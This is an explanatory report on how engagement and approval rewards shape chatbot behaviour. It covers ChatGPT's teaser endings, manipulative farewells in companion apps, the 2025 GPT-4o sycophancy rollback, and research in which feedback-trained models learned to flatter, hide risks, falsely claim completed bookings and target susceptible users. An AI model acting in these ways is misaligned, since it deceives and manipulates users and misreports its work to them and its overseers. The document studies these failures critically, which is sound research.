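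On March 3, 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), promised smoother conversations with fewer "unnecessary dead ends". GPT-5.4 Thinking followed two days later. By March 7, Reddit users were sharing examples of a new kind of ending to ChatGPT's answers, according to MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*. One answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" stylists make that can ruin the cut, without saying what it was. Some users said the promised information never came or didn't exist.

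Other endings were closer to ordinary offers. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes a complete answer to a question about heart valve replacement that ended with "If you want, I can also explain" and four topics. The last topic was famous people who had had the operation, with the remark that "there are quite a few", and the writer spent half an hour reading about them. The mobile app had a setting to turn off follow-up suggestions, but the website did not. A written instruction to end replies cleanly reduced the suggestions on the website but did not eliminate them.

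A PCWorld writer had the opposite impression that month. In *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (March 11, 2026), the writer returned to ChatGPT after several months and was relieved that the "Would you like to know more" questions had gone. Both impressions could be accurate if "If you want" endings had replaced direct questions. A penalty on question marks, for example, wouldn't stop a model from making the same offer as a statement, much as some models became overconfident when training penalized long replies. OpenAI hasn't said whether anything like this happened.

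OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for March 16 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that improves the tone of its follow-ups and "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". On May 5, GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model, and OpenAI wrote that it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". Neither entry gives figures, so it is unclear how much either behavior declined.

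In October, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding product, that can have a similar effect without a closing phrase. After a reply, a suggested next message may appear in the user's message box. The user presses Tab to accept it and still has to send it. This saves typing but makes a continued conversation weaker evidence that the user had something to add.

### Where the teasers came from

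MediaCat suggests a commercial motive, since users who stayed longer would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. It cites the analyst Benedict Evans, who noted that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. The timing is consistent with that motive, as OpenAI had begun testing ads on its two cheapest plans on February 9. OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, advertisers play no role in the wording, but OpenAI could still be rewarding longer conversations, though the motive alone isn't evidence that it is.

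MediaCat also suggests that the habit arose unintentionally, because people in tests responded to teasers and ChatGPT then produced more of them. This is conjecture, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The mechanism is plausible. OpenAI's A/B tests include usage patterns, and Pang and colleagues' chatbot asked for information more often when they used the continuation signal to select its replies. But no public evidence connects either fact to the teasers.

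Paid raters could have produced the same habit without any engagement data. A rater comparing two replies might prefer the one that offers more help, and wouldn't find out whether the promised information existed. This explanation has no direct support either.

A more charitable explanation is that closing suggestions help beginners who don't know what to ask next. The complaint on OpenAI's forum mentions this and continued engagement as the likely intentions, but this was a user's guess. OpenAI's stated wish to remove "dead ends" may not support the explanation, because the company mentions them alongside unnecessary caveats and may mean refusals rather than closing lines.

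MediaCat also considered GPT-5.4's ability to handle long conversations as a cause. That explanation is weak, because a model can continue a conversation without teasing the user into it, and the March 16 update was to GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI was able to change the wording within two weeks of releasing the model, but we can't tell from the dates whether a reward for engagement had produced that wording.

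### Farewells in companion apps

The evidence on farewell appeals is much better, because researchers have both counted them and tested their effects. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 common expressions, such as "gtg". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. Most conversations therefore end without a goodbye, but a goodbye is one of the few clear signs of disengagement in a chat log.

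The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 chats per app, a language model played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

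The average is 37.4% for the first five apps and 31.2% for all six. Of the manipulative replies, 34% told users they were leaving too soon, 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 20% pressed users to answer a question. Another 16% hinted at something the user would miss, 13% described holding the user back, and 3% ignored the goodbye. Some replies did more than one of these.

De Freitas and colleagues interpret the replies as evidence that some platforms actively exploit goodbyes. The audit can't establish this, because it recorded only the replies, not how the companies produced them. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous lover may try to stop the user from leaving even if the model wasn't trained for engagement. Chai's developers trained on conversation length, yet Chai had the lowest rate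 of the five apps with manipulative replies, so rewarding length evidently doesn't have to make such replies especially common. A companion app can also avoid them entirely, as Flourish did in the audit.

### Why people stayed and what it cost the company

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes. Participants then chose a goodbye from a list, received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and reply from an imaginary app. They rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how likely they were to stop using the app and to criticize it to others. The table shows the average results from both experiments.

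| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words sent | Intent to quit | Intent to criticize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 17.4 | 43 | 36 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 60 | 52 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 48 | 39 |
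| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 70 | 62 |

People stayed longer after all five manipulative replies than after the plain goodbye. The study's abstract reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, which can only refer to the number of messages. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold at most, an increase of 82 seconds. People sent the most messages after the hint, but these averaged only about five words each, so much of the extra conversation was probably replies like "Sure, what is it?"

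Participants rated how they had felt on receiving the reply, and the researchers tested which feelings statistically explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but none of the extra time, so angry participants seem to have written a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement. These results are less certain than the effects on time and messages, because participants rated their feelings only after the chat had ended.

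The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user wrote back after a manipulative reply. Users repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and were polite about it in 43%. Even some people whose companion had described grabbing them by the arm offered to talk again later. All of these messages would count as successes under a continuation signal.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, is stronger evidence for the curiosity gap in chat. It compared only the hint and the plain goodbye, after conversations of either 5 or 15 minutes. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It kept people equally long after short and long conversations, so its effect didn't depend on a relationship with the chatbot. However, the researchers paid all participants and decided when they should say goodbye. People who have their own reason to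 leave a companion app, such as dinner being ready, might resist more.

Clingy and coercive replies, which pleaded with the user or described physical restraint, made people more likely to say they would quit and criticize the app, and more inclined to think that the imaginary company deserved to be sued. The hint had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, although participants rated it as more manipulative than the plain reply. A company that tracked only engagement and complaints could therefore remove the pleading and keep the hint.

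The ChatGPT case suggests that this tolerance has limits. People in the experiment read one hint from an app they had never used, whereas ChatGPT's users saw teasers in answer after answer and complained within days. Repetition may make the trick easier to notice, and teasers may annoy people more when the follow-up adds nothing useful.

Farewell appeals also have fewer chances to work than teasers, which can follow every reply. If 12 to 23% of conversations contain a goodbye, and a hint adds about 3.4 messages to each of those, the average conversation grows by only 0.4 to 0.8 messages.

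### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for manipulative chatbots often include a category for keeping users, but it doesn't always cover hooks. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 660 prompts covering six kinds of manipulation. It defined one of these, "user retention", as trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. A model could therefore end every answer with a teaser and still pass, or fail for claiming to be the user's friend even if it used no hook.

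On average, the models showed this behavior in 77% of the relevant conversations, with a range from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behavior, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. All the models are several generations old.

False friendship may still affect conversation length. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest as after other messages, though this is only a correlation.

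EUDAIMONIA, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, has a category for hooks and includes newer models. Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, had the lowest rate of engagement hooks among the 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, used hooks in 36.3% of the cases that tested for them, and in 34.1% when it could reason at length before answering. These rates are also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because a message became a test case only if at least one older model had failed on it.

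The measured rate of hooks depends heavily on which model judges the replies. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, found hooks in 49.3% of all the replies it checked for them, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same replies. In a small sample, two people agreed 95% of the time about whether a reply contained a hook. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%. Verdicts also varied with the wording of the user's message. When Huang and colleagues reworded messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other category.

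Testing only the first reply can also miss hooks. Huang and colleagues searched real ChatGPT logs for conversations that began well but later went wrong. Engagement hooks made up 126 of the 273 problems they confirmed, more than any other category. The models answered without the standing instructions that companies add to their products, so they may use more or fewer hooks in an app.

### A test for a legitimate follow-up

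A follow-up is legitimate if the answer is complete without it, the offer is explicit, and the user loses nothing by declining. The table applies these three conditions to the wolf-cut and heart-valve endings, a farewell appeal from De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, and a typical ending for the sales formula.

| Ending | Complete without it? | Says what it offers? | Free to decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
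| Mentions a mistake that can ruin a wolf cut, without naming it | No | No | No |
| Offers four more topics about heart valve surgery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you" | Yes | No | No |
| Offers to subtract returned goods, after saying that the formula includes them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wolf-cut teaser fails whether or not it is true. If the mistake can ruin the haircut, the user needs to know about it before seeing a stylist, so the answer was incomplete and a user who leaves the chat misses something important. If there is no such mistake, the teaser is a lie. The assistant could fix the problem by adding one sentence to the answer that names the mistake.

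The farewell appeal offers the user nothing and makes leaving feel cruel. An AI companion could instead say goodbye and mention that the user can continue the story another day, which would meet all three conditions. The conditions don't cover whether such invitations encourage an unhealthy attachment over weeks.

The offer about returned goods passes because the user already has a working formula and knows that it includes returns. Someone who wants total sales before returns can leave at that point. If the reply hadn't mentioned that returns were included, the same offer would fail, since the user might rely on the wrong total.

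The heart-valve ending also passes, even though the TechRadar writer lost half an hour to it. The writer had a complete answer and knew what was on offer. The test is whether the user had a fair choice, and people can regret a fair choice. A stricter developer might cut the remark that "there are quite a few", which tempts the user without adding much information, or offer further topics only when they are relevant to the user's purpose. Offers after almost every reply also take time to read, which a developer would miss by judging one ending at a time.

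The test doesn't apply to questions that the assistant needs answered before it can help. If it can't write the formula without knowing which column holds the regions, it has to ask.

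## Flattery and attachment when rewards favor users coming back

A hook affects one conversation at a time, but a chatbot's personality shows in every reply, so it can also influence whether people come back. If users approve of replies that praise them and return more often to models that praise them, training on approval and choosing models by return visits will both favor flattery.

A warm reply has a friendly, caring tone, while a flattering one gives praise or agreement that the user's work or conduct doesn't deserve. Suppose a user asks what the assistant thinks of a sales formula they wrote, which skips every row with a misspelled region.

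| Tone | Mentions the error | Hides the error |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "You're nearly there, and the structure is good. It skips misspelled regions, so let's fix that." | "This is brilliant. You have a real gift for spreadsheets!" |
| Neutral | "The formula skips misspelled regions." | "The formula is correct." |

Both replies that hide the error are sycophantic, because they please the user at the expense of the truth, though only one is warm. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When people rated chatbots of high and low sycophancy, the two groups differed by 2.17 standard deviations in uncritical agreement, 1.85 in obsequiousness and only 0.46 in excitement, so an enthusiastic tone was a much weaker sign of sycophancy than agreement.

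### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. For an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI A/B tested these on some users, and a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

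OpenAI also has a Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and chats with each candidate in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. Its replies pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI released HH anyway because test users had liked it. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also had more serious effects, including validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

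Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. In its own, broader explanation, OpenAI says the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

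Suppose an honest reply scores 1 on the main reward and 0 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main reward and 1 on user approval. Suppose also that two proposed changes to training would each move 5% of the total weight from the main reward to user approval.

| Changes adopted | Weight of main reward | Weight of approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
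| Neither | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Either one | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Tests of each change alone would find the honest reply ahead, but training with both would favor the flattering one.

The accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Staff therefore had to weigh the testers' unease, without a measurement of sycophancy, against measured gains in preference and return visits.

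In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help only if the company measured satisfaction by something other than whether users came back daily, because the GPT‑4o version called HH had done well on that measure. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that the average user disliked HH or would have stopped using it.

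The rollback didn't remove the flattery completely. The restored version, called GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, and Altman had begun receiving emails about strange conversations in March, so HH is unlikely to account for most of these cases. These cases also can't show how common such crises are or whether flattery caused them.

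### Preference clicks, return rates and length

A developer can use data about users in several ways, and the evidence that OpenAI did so differs for each. Reports about GPT-4o, however, often treat approval and engagement as the same thing. For example, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes a later OpenAI plan as relying on user feedback to boost engagement.

| Use of the data | What it favors | Evidence for GPT-4o |
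|---|---|---|
| Training on preference clicks | Replies that users like as they read them | OpenAI says it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward |
| Choosing a model by return rates | Versions that people come back to, for any reason | Employees say HH had higher daily returns, and OpenAI says positive signals from test users decided the release |
| Rewarding length directly | Replies that bring another message | No public evidence |

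HH may have learned to prolong conversations because users gave a thumbs-up to friendly replies that showed interest in them, so the habit doesn't show that OpenAI rewarded length. Rewarding approval can have such side effects. For example, when Meta trained a model on heart reactions, it kept repeating affectionate goodbyes.

Since an A/B test only compares finished models, training most likely produced HH's flattery, and the test results then favored it. Removing the thumbs-up reward would have fixed only part of the problem, because selection by return rates could still favor a candidate that was flattering for another reason. Ignoring return rates would not have been enough either, because training on thumbs-up clicks could have made all the candidates flattering.

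Return visits remained a goal after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The target was company-wide, and it is unclear whether it affected the training or choice of any model.

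### Side-by-side choices and the December 2025 memo

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT presented such comparisons millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*; reprinted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

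A common way to turn choices into a reward is to give each reply a score *r* such that

*P*(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Suppose users choose the more flattering of two equally useful replies 60% of the time. Scores fitted to these choices will be ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher for the flattering reply. If an improvement in usefulness also wins 60% of comparisons, it raises the score by the same 0.41. Training can therefore raise the score as much by adding a compliment as by improving the answer, and twice as much by doing both.

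People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet these versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models. The model may have learned to please people without becoming more capable, or it may have become better at everyday tasks that the internal tests didn't cover, such as drafting an email.

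GPT-4o also brought more people to ChatGPT each day, and one person who had worked on it called the increase a "wow" bump. This is weak evidence about flattery, because the person gave no figure and the model's ability to handle audio and images may also have attracted users. According to the Journal, some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman sent employees a memo on December 1, 2025, calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to the Journal, he asked for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example. The memo is evidence that OpenAI wanted to make more use of people's preferences between replies, but not that it rewarded long conversations.

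OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. A spokeswoman said the company balances this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and that this lets it make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The reply included no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much weight user feedback now has.

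Feedback has continued to influence ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.3 Instant, the model whose teasers the company toned down in March 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That feedback may have been written complaints rather than clicks.

A click also doesn't show why the user preferred a reply. In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a prototype that tries to find out. It combines people's rankings of replies with explicit criteria for judging them. Scores based on these criteria helped predict rankings that the researchers had held back. A developer could in principle use such a method to see that people preferred a reply for its praise, and decide not to reward that.

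### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Approval training can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, talk to simulated users. Another language model predicted whether each user would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved replies more likely. They repeated this over several rounds.

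They tested four situations in which a bad reply could earn approval:

- Users in a therapy-like chat wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to tell them that it had made the booking.
- Users were undecided about a harmful action, such as trying smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
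- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

In the first version of the therapy scenario, every simulated user rewarded bad advice. The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible and had the others reward sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while behaving properly with everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart because descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

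A simple example shows why training would produce this pattern. A thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1. Of every 100 users, 98 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement scores −0.96. A model that gives each group what it approves of scores 1, which is only 0.04 more than sound advice for everyone, but it has to harm two users in every hundred to get that gain. An inspector who read 20 randomly chosen conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no harmful encouragement.

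Standard tests missed the problem too. In the 2% version, the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different after training. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but, even at 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy scenario. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

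Williams and colleagues found similar behavior after training Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which bad replies would earn approval. They argue that the simulated feedback is plausible for at least a small minority of users. The training rewarded approval after one or two turns, so it didn't test what happens when a model is rewarded for bringing people back. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were unstable.

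Five months after the paper appeared, the GPT-4o update provided evidence from a deployed product that training on real users' approval can increase flattery. There is no public evidence that the update singled out susceptible people. It flattered users in general, which helped them notice the problem within days. A model that flattered only 2% of users might have drawn far fewer complaints.

### Flattery, trust and willingness to return

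Experiments with real people have since tested whether flattery makes them want to return. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first found that 11 models, all released by 2025, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When the forum had judged that the poster was wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

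In the main experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. According to the first version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they rated its replies as better, trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. A developer who chose between these versions by users' approval or their stated intention to return would pick the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

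Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no neutral chatbot. Some of the difference may therefore reflect people's dislike of being told they were wrong rather than the appeal of flattery. The experiment also measured people's stated intentions after one conversation, which may differ from whether they come back.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version. They had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply, then removed any approval of the user's views in a second step. A third version challenged the user. In one of their experiments, 500 people tried all three without knowing which was which and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy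 to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

In a longer experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood and reported feeling better after their conversations than users of the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

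They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 points out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. Lower satisfaction was most closely associated with how near the chatbot came to seeming as understanding as the people in the user's life, rather than with how understanding it seemed on its own.

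The experiment used topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effects might be smaller in everyday use. Participants came to prefer a flattering source of advice, but because they were paid to complete the sessions, the experiment does not show that they would have visited it more often by choice.

### The protests over GPT-4o's retirement

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, but brought it back for paying subscribers within days after users complained that the new model was cold. The following January, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, with some business customers keeping access until April 3. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

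The announcement brought new protests. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, or about 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and some users tried to recreate the model on their own computers. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

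The protests may show that the model was valuable to these people. They could have switched to a newer model in the same app but chose to keep using the old one. On Reddit the previous year, a user had told Altman to take such strong bonds as "a measure of success". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially ostracized or neurodivergent people practice social skills.

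The same attachment may also be a sign of harm. Johnson added that some users might grieve as if they had lost a friend, because they were losing a support system they relied on. A bond like this can keep people coming back after it has stopped helping them, and it leaves them vulnerable if the company ends the product. In a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. That would be about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, though attachment alone doesn't mean they were dependent.

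Some people also seem to have preferred GPT-4o's replies for their own sake. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that hid which model had written each reply. Among people who posted their results, a slight majority preferred GPT-5, but many chose GPT-4o. These people chose to take the test and share their results, so the split may not be typical. The test also compared single replies, so it can't measure attachment that has grown over months.

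Users' distress at losing GPT-4o could mean that it was a helpful companion or that they couldn't stop using it. Researchers could learn more by asking users whether they had tried to cut down and by following them for several months. If users became less lonely once they adjusted, the attachment had probably been bad for them, but if they remained worse off and found no other support, the model had probably been helping them.

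### The case for warmth

Efforts to reduce flattery can make a chatbot colder, and some people benefit from warmth. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that some users valued the chatbot's validation as emotional support in difficult times or because it let them explore ideas without judgment. Others stopped trusting its opinions because it seemed to approve of everything. Some lost motivation when they realized that their confidence in their work rested on flattery.

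One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied tone and approval separately. In it, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them, in either a warm, human-like style or a machine-like one. Supportive replies made them more certain that they were right and more willing to use the chatbot again. The warm style had no significant effect on either. A developer could therefore have kept the friendly tone without distorting these readers' judgment. But one reply about an imaginary dispute is a weak test of how warmth affects a lonely person over several months.

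Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone, so the extra comfort people felt after talking to the sycophantic version probably came from its approval. That counts in favor of approval, since feeling better after talking about a difficult day is a real benefit even if it doesn't last. But the second step that made replies neutral may also have removed some ordinary sympathy, so the comparison doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot that was sympathetic about their feelings but honest about their conduct.

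A chatbot that is warm without being sycophantic may be hard to train. Ibrahim and two of the same colleagues also published a paper in Nature whose title gives its main finding, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Kind words often accompany agreement in human conversation too, so a model that learns one from examples may also learn the other.

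ChatGPT lets users choose a friendly style and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. These settings could give people the tone they miss from GPT-4o, but they might also change the advice. A developer could check by submitting the faulty sales formula many times at each level of warmth and counting how often the reply mentions the misspelled regions. If the count falls as warmth rises, users who choose a friendlier tone are also getting less honest advice.

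## Why simulated users do not leave as real users do

A developer can test a single reply by sending an assistant the same message many times, but training on whole conversations requires someone to write back. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 conversations for each training run in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Paying people to take part in that many would be slow and expensive. Old logs can't replace live participants because the logs only show how users responded to the replies they got. Developers therefore often use a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Most are now language models given a goal, such as getting a formula for sales by region, and told to write what a user would write next.

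Simulated users can write plausible requests, but they are poor at deciding when to end a conversation. This is a serious flaw for any training that involves conversation length.

### Why a language model keeps answering

A real user with a spreadsheet problem may give up because the third formula failed, because explaining the problem again is tedious, or because a meeting is about to start. None of these reasons applies to a language model playing that user.

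Most simulators are assistant models told to act like users, and their training has rewarded them for being helpful and responsive. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) argues that this training includes very few examples of brush-offs, stalling or silence. A model playing a reluctant customer therefore tends to keep the conversation going.

Writing also takes a simulator no effort. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave simulators the same tasks that people had brought to chatbots in 1,000 real conversations. The people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a character to suit each task, wrote an average of 2,102.

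A simulated user also has no other plans. The developer assigns its goal, so it can't decide that the goal isn't worth pursuing. Chen points out that paid participants in most studies of simulators are in the same position, because someone assigned to book a flight for a study doesn't really choose whether to travel.

A simulator stops only when its instructions allow it or when it reaches a turn limit. In tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer ends the conversation once it has achieved its goal. Suh and colleagues' role-playing simulators could also quit if they decided that the assistant couldn't help, but their conversations could last at most five turns. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, capped conversations at ten turns, and simulated patients who stopped earlier mostly did so because they were satisfied.

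### The chance of leaving after each turn

The formula for the length of Chai's conversations assumed that users have the same chance of continuing after every reply. More realistically, the chance of leaving depends on progress, effort and mood. A simple version is

chance of leaving = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), with *x* = −2 + 4 × solved + 0.1 × turns + 0.5 × failures.

"Solved" is 1 if the user has everything they wanted and 0 if not, "turns" is the number of turns so far, and "failures" is the number of replies that didn't work. With these invented weights, a user whose formula works at once has an 89% chance of leaving. After five turns, the chance is 18% for someone making good progress on a larger task and 73% for someone who has received five broken formulas.

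The table shows a conversation in which every formula fails. The simulator has a 2% chance of giving up after each failure and a limit of ten turns.

| After turn | Person's chance of leaving | People still there | Simulator's chance of leaving | Simulators still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 31% | 55% | 2% | 96% |
| 3 | 45% | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| 4 | 60% | 12% | 2% | 92% |
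| 5 | 73% | 3% | 2% | 90% |
| 10 | 98% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Real users become more likely to leave with each failure, while the simulator's chance of leaving stays the same until the turn limit. Conversations last an average of 2.8 turns with real users and 9.1 with the simulator.

Real conversations are usually short too. Suh and colleagues chose their limit of five turns because it covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat. If the chance of leaving were the same after every turn, it would be about 38%. That figure counts users who left satisfied as well as those who gave up.

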